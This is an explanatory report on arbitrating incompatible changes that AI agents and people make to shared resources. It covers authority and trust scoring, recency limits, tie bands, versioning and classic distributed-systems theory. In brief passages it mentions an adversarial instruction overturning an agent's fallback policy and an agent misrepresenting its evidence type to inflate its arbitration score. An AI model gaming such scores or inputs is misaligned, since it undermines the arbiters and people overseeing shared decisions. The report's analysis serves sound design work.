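# Arbitrating conflicting actions by AI agents and people on shared resources

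## What happens when two actors want incompatible changes

Conflict arbitration is the process of deciding which of several incompatible changes to a shared resource takes effect. The problem is old in databases, where different programs try to update the same records. It now arises in a new form with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in a loop, reading files or web services, choosing a step and calling software tools that change things. Several agents may edit one code repository, calendar, budget or customer record at the same time as the people who own it. When their changes cannot all stand, a rule, a program or a person must determine which ones do.

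Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study funded by the Australian government, and found that hardly any were deliberately connecting their agents as of mid-2026. Agents working for different employees still come into contact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. According to *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on coordinating agents' access to shared data, the common agent-building toolkits LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI do not track which agent owns a write, so developers learn of a conflict afterwards, if at all.

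### A shop, its owner and two agents

Suppose a shop's public web page shows a status (open or closed) and a table of opening hours. The shop used to be closed on Mondays, but from this week it opens on Mondays. At 8:55 on Monday, a scheduling agent, which is supposed to keep the status right, reads the old table. At 8:56, an hours agent enters the new hours. At 8:57, the owner unlocks the door and sets the status to open. At 8:58, the scheduling agent finishes its work and sets the status to closed.

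The story extends an example from *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026), which proposes a protocol for controlling the changes that agents make. In the original, an agent with outdated data marks a service offline while a human operator marks it online. An ordinary web interface accepts both requests, and the record flips back and forth.

The owner and the two agents are all *actors*. An actor is any person, AI agent or ordinary program that can propose a change to a shared resource. Each agent also has a *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for and answers to, here the owner. A *proposal* is a change that an actor has asked for but that has not yet taken effect. In most software, a request to change the status takes effect immediately. In He and Yu's system, actors instead submit the outcome they want, and the system checks it against the current state and a set of rules before changing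 anything.

Two proposals are in *conflict* if they cannot both take effect, such as setting the same status to open and to closed, or if together they leave a state that the actors could not have produced by acting one at a time, in any order. The second kind is easy to miss because the actors may not overwrite each other's work. Suppose the status reads open and the table lists Monday as closed. The scheduling agent is instructed to make the status match the table, and the hours agent is instructed to make the table match the status. Either agent alone would fix the page. But if both read the page before either writes, the scheduling agent changes the status to closed and the hours agent changes the table to open, so the two still disagree.

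*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces such a case on a live cluster of servers. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty software version, while another was preparing a trial copy of one of them. The repairing agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the copying agent read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the trial copy ended up on the faulty version.

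An *arbiter* is the component or person that decides which conflicting proposal takes effect. In the shop, it could go by *authority*, a fixed rank that comes with an actor's role, in which case the owner would win. It could also use a *trust score*, a number, usually from 0 to 1, that changes with an actor's record, so a scheduling agent with a history of mistakes would count for less. A *recency bound* is the maximum age at which a proposal, or the information behind it, still counts. Those two ages can differ. At 8:58 the scheduling agent's proposal is new, but the reading behind it is three minutes old and has been wrong for two minutes. If these signals don't settle the conflict, *escalation* passes it to a person or a higher-ranked arbiter. He and Yu use all of these, with a weighted score for authority and trust.

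Database theory names two errors that can occur on the page even when every actor does its job. A *stale read* is a value that another actor has changed since the reader fetched it, like the scheduling agent's copy of the table from 8:56 onward. A *lost update* happens when two actors start from the same version, each changes its own part, and the later write overwrites the earlier one. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures of agent teams are problems of this sort. It gives the example of two coding agents that work on different functions in one file, where whichever saves last silently discards the other's work.

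The hours agent could lose its update in the same way. If the page's software keeps status and hours in a single record, and the scheduling agent writes the whole record back at 8:58, it overwrites the new Monday hours along with the owner's status. The hours survive if the software stores them separately. Whether the hours agent is involved in a conflict therefore depends partly on a storage decision that none of the actors made.

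### Reasoning takes longer than writing

Ordinary programs also run into stale reads, but the gap between reading and writing is far longer for an AI agent. According to Lyu and colleagues, an agent's run takes seconds to minutes, while a database transaction takes milliseconds. A 45-second run is 9,000 times as long as a five-millisecond transaction, and other actors can change the resource at any point during the run. Yang and colleagues note that the agent's reasoning doesn't touch the shared resource. The resource therefore looks idle to everyone else while the agent is deciding what to do with it.

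Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works in a single turn, from when it starts on a request until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. One turn can contain many reads and writes, so these figures overstate the typical gap between a read and the write that depends on it. But an agent that reads a file at the start of a turn and never rereads it may still be using the old value at the end.

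An agent keeps relying on a value it has read because every result goes into its context, the running text from which the model works, and stays there as a fixed premise. An agent that has read "closed on Mondays" in a table keeps working from that until it reads the table again or receives a message about the change. Lyu and colleagues point out that agents also read broadly, sometimes searching an entire repository, so they hold a lot of information that can go out of date, though much of it will have no bearing on the task. Locks and retries, the standard database remedies, suit short transactions but become inefficient over the longer periods over which agents work. Yang and colleagues accept that the risk is lower for agents whose inputs do not overlap, and that weak reasoning or planning may be the bigger problem for them.

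### Timing, facts and goals

The log of the shop's page shows "open" at 8:57 and "closed" at 8:58. Several situations could produce these entries, and they need different remedies.

In the example so far, the problem is bad timing. All the actors want a correct page, and if the scheduling agent had read the table two minutes later, it would have set the status to open itself. Making the agent read the table again, or having the actors work in a set order, solves the problem, and no actor has to give up what it wants. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "miscoordination" for agents that share a goal but fail to cooperate, and reserve "conflict" for agents with different goals. This report uses "conflict" more broadly. They also observe that private information can cause either one.

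Compatible goals can also come from different people. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) describes two developers who each send an agent to change how a program sorts a list. One wants the sort to ignore capitalization and the other wants an option for descending order. The agents may rewrite the same line in ways that clash, although a single line could do both jobs. Mediratta and colleagues built a set of paired tasks to study such situations, labeling a pair "contradictory" when both tasks change the same code and a mechanical merge fails. The label is a little misleading because they kept only pairs that had a joint solution, so an arbiter that chose one task over the other would be refusing a request it could have granted.

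Suppose the scheduling agent has the new table but has also read a notice about a burst water pipe in the street, and infers that the shop must be shut. The owner is standing at the counter. This is a disagreement about a fact, and someone can settle it by checking the door. Ranking the actors helps only to the extent that higher-ranked actors know more. An owner usually knows whether the shop is open, but a sensor on the lock may be more reliable when the owner is on holiday. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which an agent must choose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sends false reports. The agent can identify the bad source only by noticing where the reports disagree.

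Sometimes the goals themselves are incompatible. Say the shop has two owners, one who wants to trade on Monday and one who wants to close for stocktaking. Both have read the table and know whether the door is locked, so fresh data wouldn't settle their disagreement. Somebody has to choose, or the parties have to ask for something else. Anthropic set up this kind of conflict by telling three agents to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues (1999) explain in *Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems* that agents can resolve many conflicts by agreeing who does what and when, but if no schedule is satisfactory, they may have to renegotiate the goals themselves or the way they evaluate them.

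Many everyday cases fall in between. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave different users' agents a resource too small for everyone: an overnight budget for AI usage, a clinic calendar with no free slots, or a group food order with a spending cap. The users' requests compete but leave room for useful compromises.

A rule that only ranks proposals cannot distinguish between these situations. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different principals, has the system attach a category to every conflict it reports, with separate categories for concurrent writes, contradictory assumptions and clashing goals. That seems like the right information to record, but whoever assigns the category must still tell the conflicts apart, and the protocol leaves the method of detection to each implementer.

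### Changes that nobody can take back

If the arbiter wrongly leaves the page at "closed", the owner can correct it a minute later. The same goes for a false entry in an agent's memory. But the correction doesn't undo what people and agents did in the meantime, such as customers reading the page and going elsewhere. Some actions can't be corrected at all. Lyu and colleagues have each tool save what it needs to reverse its own change, such as the old settings of a server, but they found no way to do this for sending external mail or making a payment. Their system holds such an action back until every agent ahead in the order has finished.

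Qian and colleagues let the participants decide in advance whether agents will make changes and report them afterwards, or ask for permission first. They recommend asking first when several organisations are involved. For irreversible actions, arbitration seems useful only if agents ask first, because an arbiter who rules after a payment has been made, for example, can only assign blame or ask for a refund.

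Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic classed 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible, and a typical example was sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude classified each action separately, with limited information about the surrounding system.

### One principal or several

Both of the shop's agents answer to the owner, who can settle any dispute between them. Suppose instead that the scheduling agent belongs to the shopping centre that lets the premises, and the hours agent belongs to a delivery company that lists the shop. Each company can instruct only its own agent. Qian and colleagues argue that this is a different kind of problem, because there is no default authority to appeal to. The principals have to agree on a resolution, follow a policy they accepted beforehand, or turn to an arbiter they both recognise.

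The arbiter's usual signals are also weaker when the actors belong to different organisations. Authority ranks come from roles inside an organisation, and two companies don't share a set of roles. Someone has to maintain trust scores, and participants with different principals may have reasons to misreport what happened.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may work in a shared environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. Agreed rules can appoint an arbiter, so a conflict has nobody to decide it only when the principals have agreed on nothing. Mediratta and colleagues consider it impractical for large codebases to route every request through one central planner instead, because the planner would have to gather requests from thousands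 of people and would become a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers can use formal analysis to prove that a rule always reaches the same decision from the same inputs, or that no rule can have some combination of properties, but not that the owner deserved to win. Developers can test whether a prototype behaves as designed, though usually on cases they picked themselves. Experiments with working agents are better for estimating how often agents conflict and how much time and computation a remedy takes, but experimenters tend to create more contention than ordinary work would.

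Trust scores need a different sort of check, because people may try to influence them. Researchers can use a live reputation registry, a public record in which parties rate agents, to observe how raters behave when they have something to gain, but they often cannot determine from it which agents deserved their ratings. Records of real collisions prove that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, since people rarely write up a conflict that did no harm. Studies of human reviewers also matter, because many designs leave the hard cases to a person. These studies test whether that person has the time, information and attention to decide better than the rule did.

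## Scoring rules that rank proposals by authority, trust and age

A scoring rule gives each conflicting proposal a number, and the highest-scoring one takes effect. The OpenKedge protocol by He and Yu includes a simple scoring rule.

The system first tests for a conflict by translating each proposal into the facts it would make true, such as "the shop is open". Two proposals conflict if their facts cannot both be true or if they would put the same resource into incompatible states. Otherwise both go ahead. On the shop's page, the owner's "open" conflicts with the scheduling agent's "closed". The hours agent's new table conflicts with neither, unless a rule requires the status to match the table.

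If there is a conflict, the system calculates a priority for each proposal:

priority = α × authority + β × trust

Trust runs from 0 to 1, and the operator chooses the weights α and β. He and Yu don't suggest values for the weights or a scale for authority, so the examples below also score authority from 0 to 1.

The sum doesn't include age, which the system uses only as a limit. The system measures a proposal's age from the time it originated, and a proposal over the maximum age can't win, however high its priority. This recency bound excludes proposals that arrive late, but not recent ones based on stale reads, like the scheduling agent's.

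If the conflict is still ambiguous after all this, the system escalates it. He and Yu's example of ambiguity is two exactly equal priorities.

### An hour of protection for the owner

The policy that He and Yu print from their prototype forbids an agent to update a business's operating status if the owner has changed it within the last 3,600 seconds and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. Unlike the scoring rule, this policy has no α or β, doesn't require a trust score for the owner, and never compares two proposals.

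Suppose the owner sets the status to "open" at 8:57 and the scheduling agent submits "closed" a minute later. This policy blocks the change if the agent's trust score is 0.79 but allows it if the score is 0.80. The protection ends at 9:57, and from then on even an agent with a trust score of 0.1 could overwrite the owner's entry, unless another policy stopped it.

The policy covers a case that the formula misses, although its sharp cutoffs look arbitrary. He and Yu's formula ranks proposals that are pending together. If the owner's change took effect a minute ago, it is no longer a proposal, so an arbiter that scored only pending proposals would let the agent's "closed" through. The policy is also easier to explain to an owner, because "an hour" and "0.8" are easier to remember than a weighted sum.

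### When trust overrides rank

Suppose both weights are 0.5. The owner has authority 1.0 and trust 0.5, and the scheduling agent has authority 0.6 and trust 0.95. The owner's priority is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The agent's priority is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775, so the agent wins and the page reads "closed" even though the shop is open and the owner is in it.

The owner's trust score of 0.5 could be the starting value for actors without a record, rather than a sign that the owner is often wrong. An owner who edits the page twice a month will build a record far more slowly than an agent that edits it every day, so the agent's score may overtake the owner's mainly because the agent edits more often.

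In general, the lower-ranked actor wins when β times its advantage in trust is greater than α times the gap in authority. The advantage in trust can't be more than 1, which is the difference between a perfect score and the worst possible one. Higher rank therefore always wins if

α × smallest authority gap > β

where the smallest gap is the one between the two closest ranks. For an owner at 1.0 and agents at 0.6, the gap is 0.4. If the weights add up to 1, α has to be above 1/1.4, or about 0.714. At α = 0.72, an owner with a trust score of zero still beats an agent with a perfect one, by 0.72 to 0.712. Ranks that are only 0.1 apart need an α above 0.909. With equal weights no gap is large enough, because it would have to be greater than 1.

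A weighted sum that meets this condition produces the same order as ranking by authority first and using trust only to break ties. A designer who wants higher authority to always win might as well write the rule that way. That version is also safer to maintain, because it needs no adjustment when authority levels change. With the weighted sum, if somebody later adds a manager with authority 0.9, the smallest gap shrinks to 0.1, and an α of 0.72 no longer guarantees that the owner beats the manager.

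The sum is more useful if trust should override some differences in rank but not others. For example, if α stays at 0.72 and a second agent is added with authority 0.5, neither agent can beat the owner, but the lower-ranked agent can beat the other if its trust score is more than about 0.26 higher.

*S5-SHB Agent* (Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues, 2026) publishes its weights for a smart home in which specialised agents control the devices. Each agent has a fixed priority, from 0.4 for maintenance to 0.9 for health and 1.0 for safety. When agents send different commands to the same device, the safety agent always wins. Conflicts that don't involve it go to a language model, then to a score, and finally to priority alone. The score is 0.6 times a machine-learning prediction that the decision will be accepted, plus 0.4 times the agent's priority.

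The score alone doesn't guarantee that a higher-ranked agent wins. Even the widest gap in rank, the 0.6 between safety and maintenance, adds only 0.24 to the score, while the prediction can add up to 0.6. The health agent would lose to the maintenance agent if the prediction for maintenance were more than about 0.33 higher. Only the separate override guarantees that the safety agent wins. It seems sensible to use a separate rule for the rank that must never lose and a score for the rest, but health probably deserves similar protection against maintenance.

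Ranking by authority first also has a drawback. An owner who is on holiday and sets the door's status from memory still overrides an accurate sensor on the lock. The trust score counts only between actors of equal rank, so it is never used if every actor has a different rank. That is fine when the dispute is about what the owner wants, but when it is about whether the door is locked, the trust score is the most useful information and the ranking ignores it.

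### Age as part of the score

Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, add age into the sum. Their system, the Conflict Resolution Tracer (CRT), chooses between contradictory claims that agents write to a shared memory. It gives each claim the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = (recency + evidence + trust) / 3

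Recency starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours by default. The evidence score is a weight for the kind of support the system has verified, multiplied by that support's relevance. User input counts 1.00, a database record 0.90, the output of a tool such as a sensor 0.85, a document 0.75 and an agent's bare claim 0.30. Evidence without a valid source counts 0.10. Trust is based on the agent's record in the subject area and starts at 0.5. Agents can also report their confidence, but the system leaves it out of the score because an agent could inflate it.

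The rule has a *tie band* of 0.05. If the scores differ by less than that, the system picks no winner, keeps the existing record active and stores the new claim as a pending alternative. Each component has a weight of one third, so a difference in one component alone has to reach 0.15 to decide a conflict, and user input can't win against a database record on evidence alone.

The score has no term for the rank of an actor's role. A user's input counts only as evidence, so trust and recency can outweigh it. A fresh, unsupported claim from an agent with a trust score of 0.95 scores (1 + 0.30 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.75. A day-old claim based on user input, from an agent with neutral trust, scores (0.5 + 1.00 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.667, so the unsupported claim replaces it.

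The winner can also depend on when the system compares the claims. Suppose a document claim is made now and another claim rests on user input from 24 hours ago. Both are fully relevant and come from agents with trust 0.5. The table shows their scores if the system compares them immediately or later.

| Time of comparison | Document claim | User input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.750 | 0.667 | Document wins by 0.083 |
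| 24 hours later | 0.583 | 0.583 | Undecided |
| 72 hours later | 0.458 | 0.521 | User input wins by 0.0625 |

No new information arrives between the first row and the last. The document claim is always 24 hours newer than the user input, but its advantage in recency starts at 0.5 and halves every day. The user input's advantage in evidence stays at 0.25. The document wins for about the first 7.7 hours, the conflict is undecided until about 55.7 hours, and after that the user input wins.

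The system normally compares claims when a new one arrives, so a 72-hour delay would be unusual. But a failed connection could delay a claim, or an operator could review the pending alternatives days later. Always calculating the scores as of a fixed moment, such as the time of the newer claim, would easily avoid the reversal. Anyone replaying the decision also needs to know that moment, because the same claims can produce a different winner with a different reference time.

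A strict age limit has a similar weakness, because a delay unrelated to either proposal can change which one wins. Suppose the maximum age in He and Yu's rule is ten minutes, and an owner's proposal is nine minutes old when an agent submits a competing one. If the arbiter decides immediately, the owner can win on authority. If the arbiter is busy for two minutes, the owner's proposal expires and the agent wins.

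*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses versions to detect outdated commands. Agents in this smart-home system share a record of the home's state, and each version of the record has an identifier. A command can carry the identifier of the version its sender last saw, and the coordinating agent rejects the command if the relevant state has changed since. On the shop's page, the scheduling agent's proposal would refer to the 8:55 version. The hours agent changed the table at 8:56, so the system would reject the proposal and make the scheduling agent reread the table, which would leave no conflicting proposals to rank. Comparing versions seems like a better test of staleness than any age limit, as long as the system can tell which changes are relevant.

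### Close scores and the order of arrival

Two actors with long records will almost never have exactly equal priorities, because trust can take any value between 0 and 1. If two agents have the same authority and their trust scores are equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, scores stored to three decimal places will match about one time in a thousand. Scores stored to twelve decimal places will match about one time in a trillion.

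Exact ties will mostly occur between newcomers with the same starting score, or between agents that have done only a few tasks. If trust is a simple success rate, four successes out of five and eight out of ten both give 0.8. A system that escalates only exact ties will send a person some conflicts between unknown agents, which is reasonable. But it will decide between scores of 0.7750 and 0.7749 by itself, even though a difference that small is no evidence about who is right. He and Yu mention exact equality only as an example, so a developer could escalate near-ties as well.

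Two sums that are equal on paper can differ in their last digit when a computer calculates them, and different machines may round them differently. Jlassi and colleagues round scores to twelve decimal places before comparing them, so that every machine reaches the same decision.

The tie band handles near-ties, but it makes the result depend on the order in which claims arrive. Suppose claims A, B and C score 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, the scores don't change, and the existing record stays when a comparison is undecided.

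- If they arrive in the order A, B, C, then B is only 0.04 ahead of A, so A stays. C is 0.08 ahead of A and replaces it. The system ends with C.
- If they arrive in the order B, A, C, then A is only 0.04 behind B, so B stays. C is only 0.04 ahead of B, so B stays again. The system ends with B.

C wins in four of the six possible orders, and B wins in the other two. Without a tie band, C would win in all six. The scores of A and B are close enough to count as a tie, as are those of B and C, but A and C are far enough apart to decide between them. The result therefore depends on which pairs the system compares.

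An actor can benefit from writing first, because an active claim survives any challenger that outscores it by less than 0.05. In Jlassi and colleagues' rule, this advantage fades as the active claim ages. A new claim with the same evidence and trust can replace the active one only when the active one is about 5.6 hours old or older.

That would be a problem if the shop's owner entered "open" at 9:00, felt ill and entered "closed" at 11:00. Both entries are user input with the same trust, so their scores would differ by about 0.02 and the page would stay at "open". Any real deployment would presumably let actors revise their own entries, but the rule as written has no such exception. The rule fits claims about things that rarely change, where a contradiction suggests that one claim was wrong all along. In this case, the "open" entry was correct at 9:00 and became outdated when the shop's status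 changed.

One remedy is to compare all the claims, including pending ones, each time a new one arrives, and choose a winner only if the best leads the second best by at least 0.05. In the example, C leads B by 0.04, so once all three have arrived the system escalates to a person, whatever their order. The page still has to show something while the person decides, and what it shows may depend on who wrote first. Jlassi and colleagues saw a similar effect in their tests, where submitting the same claims concurrently changed which ones ended up active, though the system didn't lose any.

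A tie band also raises the α needed to protect rank. At α = 0.72, the owner's worst-case lead over an agent is 0.008, which is inside a band of 0.05, so the conflict would be undecided. For the owner to win outright every time, α × gap must exceed β by at least the width of the band. With a gap of 0.4 and weights that add up to 1, α must be at least 0.75.

### Ranking evidence in tiers

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SEPM*, rank evidence without adding anything up. Their system helps a team of agents keep a shared record of a task, and it must decide what to believe when the agents' reports disagree. It drops any evidence with a confidence below 0.70, then looks only at the strongest tier that remains. The tiers, from strongest to weakest, are:

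- the environment itself or an official record
- a tool's observation
- a verified artifact, such as a file that someone has checked
- an agent's inference

If the evidence in that tier agrees, the system accepts it. If one source has reported two different values, the system uses the later one, or leaves the fact unresolved if both have the same timestamp. If different sources disagree, the system needs a fresh observation. Confidence decides only whether evidence is eligible, so an agent can't override a tool just by being confident.

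Under this rule, ten agents that infer the shop is shut can't outvote one sensor on the door. Nor does the decision reverse after three days, which can happen with a decaying score. The ill owner's "closed" replaces the earlier "open" if the system treats the owner's entries as one source in one tier.

This rule, too, has a sharp cutoff, so it drops an official record with a confidence of 0.69 and uses a tool observation at 0.71 instead. It could also rank an old official record above a newer, better observation. Liu and colleagues reduce that risk by making the system check again whenever a newer report conflicts with what it has stored.

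Tiers work for disputes about facts, such as the one over the burst pipe, where the system can check the door, but they don't help the two owners who want different things on Monday.

### Settling the order before the conflict

Some designers have the principals decide conflicts of that kind in advance. Besanson (2026) proposes this in *SARC* for companies whose agents work under legal obligations. The people who deploy the agents must write down how to resolve conflicts between constraints, and the system escalates any conflict that these rules don't cover. Besanson rejects letting agents negotiate a solution in ordinary language while they work, because an auditor couldn't check the result.

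SARC ranks constraints by their source, not by who invokes them. When several constraints trigger escalation, regulatory ones come first, then contractual, then operational. A second order, also declared in advance by the deployers, breaks any remaining ties. Hard constraints aren't ranked, because any one of them can block an action.

When an action involves several principals, the deployers must say whether it needs the authority of all of them or of any one. Besanson makes "all" the default, because otherwise an agent could act on an incomplete approval. Either choice has a drawback for the shop's two owners. Requiring both to approve a change of status leaves the page with the status it had before they disagreed, while requiring only one means the page can flip back and forth.

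SARC is also relevant to the authority term in He and Yu's formula, which requires someone to decide how high an agent ranks when it acts for the owner. SARC gives an agent only the permissions that every actor in the chain of delegation holds, so authority can shrink but not grow as work passes from one agent to another. An agent acting for the owner therefore doesn't automatically rank as high as the owner.

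In *Who Decides the Trade-off?*, Yamazaki (2026) looks at a related problem inside a single agent. A principal may give an agent several constraints that it can't satisfy together, such as a budget and a deadline. The agent then has to sacrifice one, and since a language model picks its words partly at random, it may choose differently each time. The agent lacks what Yamazaki calls a "resolution policy", a fixed trade-off that the principal commits to beforehand.

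Across 2,956 trials on two leading language models, Yamazaki found that one fallback instruction reduced deviations from 84% to 0%, but a single adversarial instruction completely reversed the result. A principal who writes "if you can't do both, keep to the budget" into an agent's instructions will probably get that behaviour in normal use, but has no guarantee. Yamazaki argues for enforcing the policy outside the model, where text in the prompt can't change it. The same argument applies to an arbiter between several actors.

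A system must also define who may apply a policy. In Qian and colleagues' protocol, only an owner or arbiter can resolve a conflict before escalation, and only the escalation target or an arbiter can do so afterwards, so a high score alone doesn't entitle an agent to decide.

### The case for fixed rules, and what they leave out

A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same inputs, so an operator can rerun a disputed decision and see which number decided it. He and Yu's system returns approve, reject or escalate as a function of the policy, the current context and the log of past events, and it records the proposal, the context, the decision and the rules it applied. If the owner asks why the page said "closed", the operator can point to the scores, 0.775 against 0.75. The owner may think that's a bad reason but can see what to change.

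A language model acting as arbiter can also explain its decision, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached that decision. Jlassi and colleagues cite research showing that such models favour longer answers and answers in certain positions, and that their decisions change with the order of the prompt. An agent could also try to persuade the model. It can't persuade a formula, but it can manipulate the formula's inputs. In Jlassi and colleagues' system, an agent with a valid signing key could misrepresent the type of its evidence, and presenting a bare claim as a database record would add 0.2 to its score.

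Even a system that learns its weights can keep this kind of record. Jlassi and colleagues don't claim that equal weights are best, and they suggest fitting the weights to the relative harm of wrongly replacing a record and of leaving a conflict undecided. To keep decisions repeatable, the system would have to freeze each set of learned weights as a numbered version and note which version it used. Jlassi and colleagues also warn that anyone who can influence the judgments the system learns from gains some control over the weights.

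A repeatable rule can still be wrong. If α is too low, the agent will beat the owner every Monday. He and Yu acknowledge that hand-written policies require people to foresee the situations in which they will apply. The weights are also hard to choose, because they determine how much accuracy makes up for one step in the hierarchy.

Myers and Morley (2002) raised this objection in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, which considers when an agent controlling a truck or helicopter in a simulated disaster should drop its current task for a new one. A single function could combine the tasks' priorities with the cost of switching, but they wrote that such functions are "notoriously difficult to define" because they relate values that aren't directly comparable. Asking a human supervisor every time would avoid this problem but could overburden the supervisor. They favoured written policies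 for cases people can foresee, such as switching only if the new task has higher priority and the cost is below 0.5, with the supervisor deciding the rest.

A more basic objection is that a rule like He and Yu's scores a proposal more by who makes it than by what it contains. Authority and trust both belong to the actor, so if the owner and the agent swapped proposals, their priorities would stay the same and the agent would now win with "open". An agent that has earned trust by correcting opening hours gets the same score when it proposes to delete the customer list. He and Yu's system does check content in other ways. For example, a policy can reject the deletion of a server that other services still need. But the formula ranks the proposals that pass such checks by who made them. The evidence term in CRT is an improvement, because it depends on the support for the particular claim.

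Myers and Morley also show how a system could score the proposal itself. A supervisor gives an agent pieces of guidance, each with a priority. The system scores every possible plan by adding the priorities of the guidance it satisfies and subtracting the priorities of the guidance it violates. For the shop, suppose "match the table of hours" has priority 2 and "never show closed while the door is unlocked" has priority 5. If the door is unlocked while the table still lists Monday as closed, "closed" scores 2 − 5 = −3 and "open" scores 5 − 2 = 3. The page shows "open", regardless of who proposed it. The method needs a supervisor who has thought of the relevant guidance, and somebody again has to choose the priorities.

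The coordinating agent in Zhan and colleagues' smart home is a language model and doesn't use a score. In their demonstration, a user had asked for lighting suited to working from home, and a scheduled evening routine then proposed dimming the lights to 20%. The agent looked at the history and kept the user's setting, because the user had asked for it explicitly and the routine had merely reached its scheduled time. A rule that favoured the newest proposal would have dimmed the lights. The agent's decision was probably right, and the system saved the reasoning, but the model could decide differently if the same conflict came up again.

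A fixed rule would handle this conflict just as well, for example "a scheduled routine can't override a user's request from the last few hours", but somebody would have to think of the rule beforehand and choose the number of hours. The conflict between the two owners is harder for any rule that judges content. Both proposals are reasonable and both owners have their facts right, so the only question left is who has the right to decide.

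## What distributed-systems theory guarantees and what it leaves undecided

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have built a theory for programs that share data. It offers proofs about when changes take effect, in what order, and whether every copy of the data ends up the same. It mostly does not cover who has the right to decide.

### Ordering events without a shared clock

When computers work together by sending messages, it is sometimes impossible to tell which of two events came first. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) therefore defines "happened before" more narrowly. One event happened before another if both occurred in that order in the same process (a running program), if the first was the sending of a message and the second its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events are concurrent if neither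 happened before the other.

Lamport gives each process a counter, called a logical clock. A process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to each message it sends. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. An event that happened before another therefore has the lower number. Sorting events by number, and breaking ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes, produces one sequence that every process can work out for itself.

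Lamport used this sequence to share a resource that only one process can use at a time. Two requests conflict if both are waiting, and the one with the lower number goes first. He proved that two processes never hold the resource at once, that requests succeed in the order they were made if they have an order, and that every request eventually succeeds as long as each holder eventually releases the resource. He left open which of two concurrent requests should go first. A single crashed process halts the system, because each process must receive messages from all the others.

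In the shop, the owner's "open" and the scheduling agent's "closed" are concurrent if neither actor has received a message that reflects the other's action. Their counters then mostly show how busy each has been, and give no information about whether the door should be open. An agent that has exchanged 50 messages might be at 50 while the owner is at 3. A rule that serves the lowest number first favours the owner, and a rule that keeps the write with the highest number favours the agent.

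People also pass on information outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend, who enters another request on a different computer. The system may put the friend's request first. Lamport suggested either having the caller pass on the timestamp of the first request or using physical clocks that agree closely enough.

### Keeping the latest write

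*Last-writer-wins*, the rule that keeps the write with the latest timestamp, is even older. Johnson and Thomas (1975), in *The Maintenance of Duplicate Databases*, designed it for a database of network users with copies at several sites. Each write carries a timestamp and the identifier of the site where it originated. Two writes conflict if they set the same entry, and each copy keeps the one with the later timestamp, breaking ties by an arbitrary order of sites. Once changes stop and every copy has received every write, the copies are identical.

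The rule handles only plain assignments. Johnson and Thomas excluded changes that depend on the old value, such as "add one to the stock". A deletion also has to leave a marker until every copy has recorded the deletion, or a delayed write could bring the entry back.

Clock errors can also determine which write survives. Suppose the shop's page has one copy on the scheduling agent's server and another on the till, and the server's clock is ten minutes fast. At 8:50 the agent writes "closed", which the server stamps 9:00. At 8:57 the owner unlocks the door and writes "open", which the till stamps 8:57. Both copies keep "closed" because its timestamp is later. They will also discard the owner's retries at 8:58 and 8:59, possibly without an error message. Johnson and Thomas described this kind of failure in their conclusion and warned that its probability could never be zero.

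*A Solution to the Update Problem for Multiple Copy Data Bases* (Thomas, 1976) fixed part of the problem. Thomas's system stamps an update with the local time or with one more than the latest timestamp among the values the update is based on, whichever is later. If the till has already received "closed" with the timestamp 9:00, the owner's "open" gets a timestamp just after 9:00 and wins. Lamport's counters have the same effect. In his later commentary on *Time, Clocks*, Lamport recalled that the 1975 algorithm "essentially violated causality" and that he began by writing a short note to correct it.

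Even with perfect clocks, the scheduling agent's outdated "closed" would win in the original story, because last-writer-wins compares only when the writes were made, not how old the information behind them was.

### Locks and deadlock

Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976), in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System*, grouped reads and writes into transactions. In their example, two numbers, A and B, must stay equal. One transaction adds 100 to each, and the other doubles each. If both numbers start at 50 and the doubling runs between the two additions, A ends at 300 and B at 200.

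Two-phase locking prevents this. A transaction must lock each item before using it, and can't take any new locks once it has released one. Two transactions conflict when one needs an item the other has locked, and the one holding the lock goes first. (Many systems have separate locks for reading and writing, so that two readers don't conflict.) Eswaran and colleagues proved that the outcome is always the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order, a guarantee called *serializability*.

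Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), in *Two Phase Locking*, prove by contradiction that two-phase locking makes transactions serializable. Suppose transaction 1 has to come before transaction 2 because of one item, and after it because of another. Then transaction 1 released a lock before transaction 2 took it, and transaction 2 later released a lock that transaction 1 then took. So transaction 1 took a lock after releasing one, which two-phase locking forbids. The same argument works for loops of three or more transactions.

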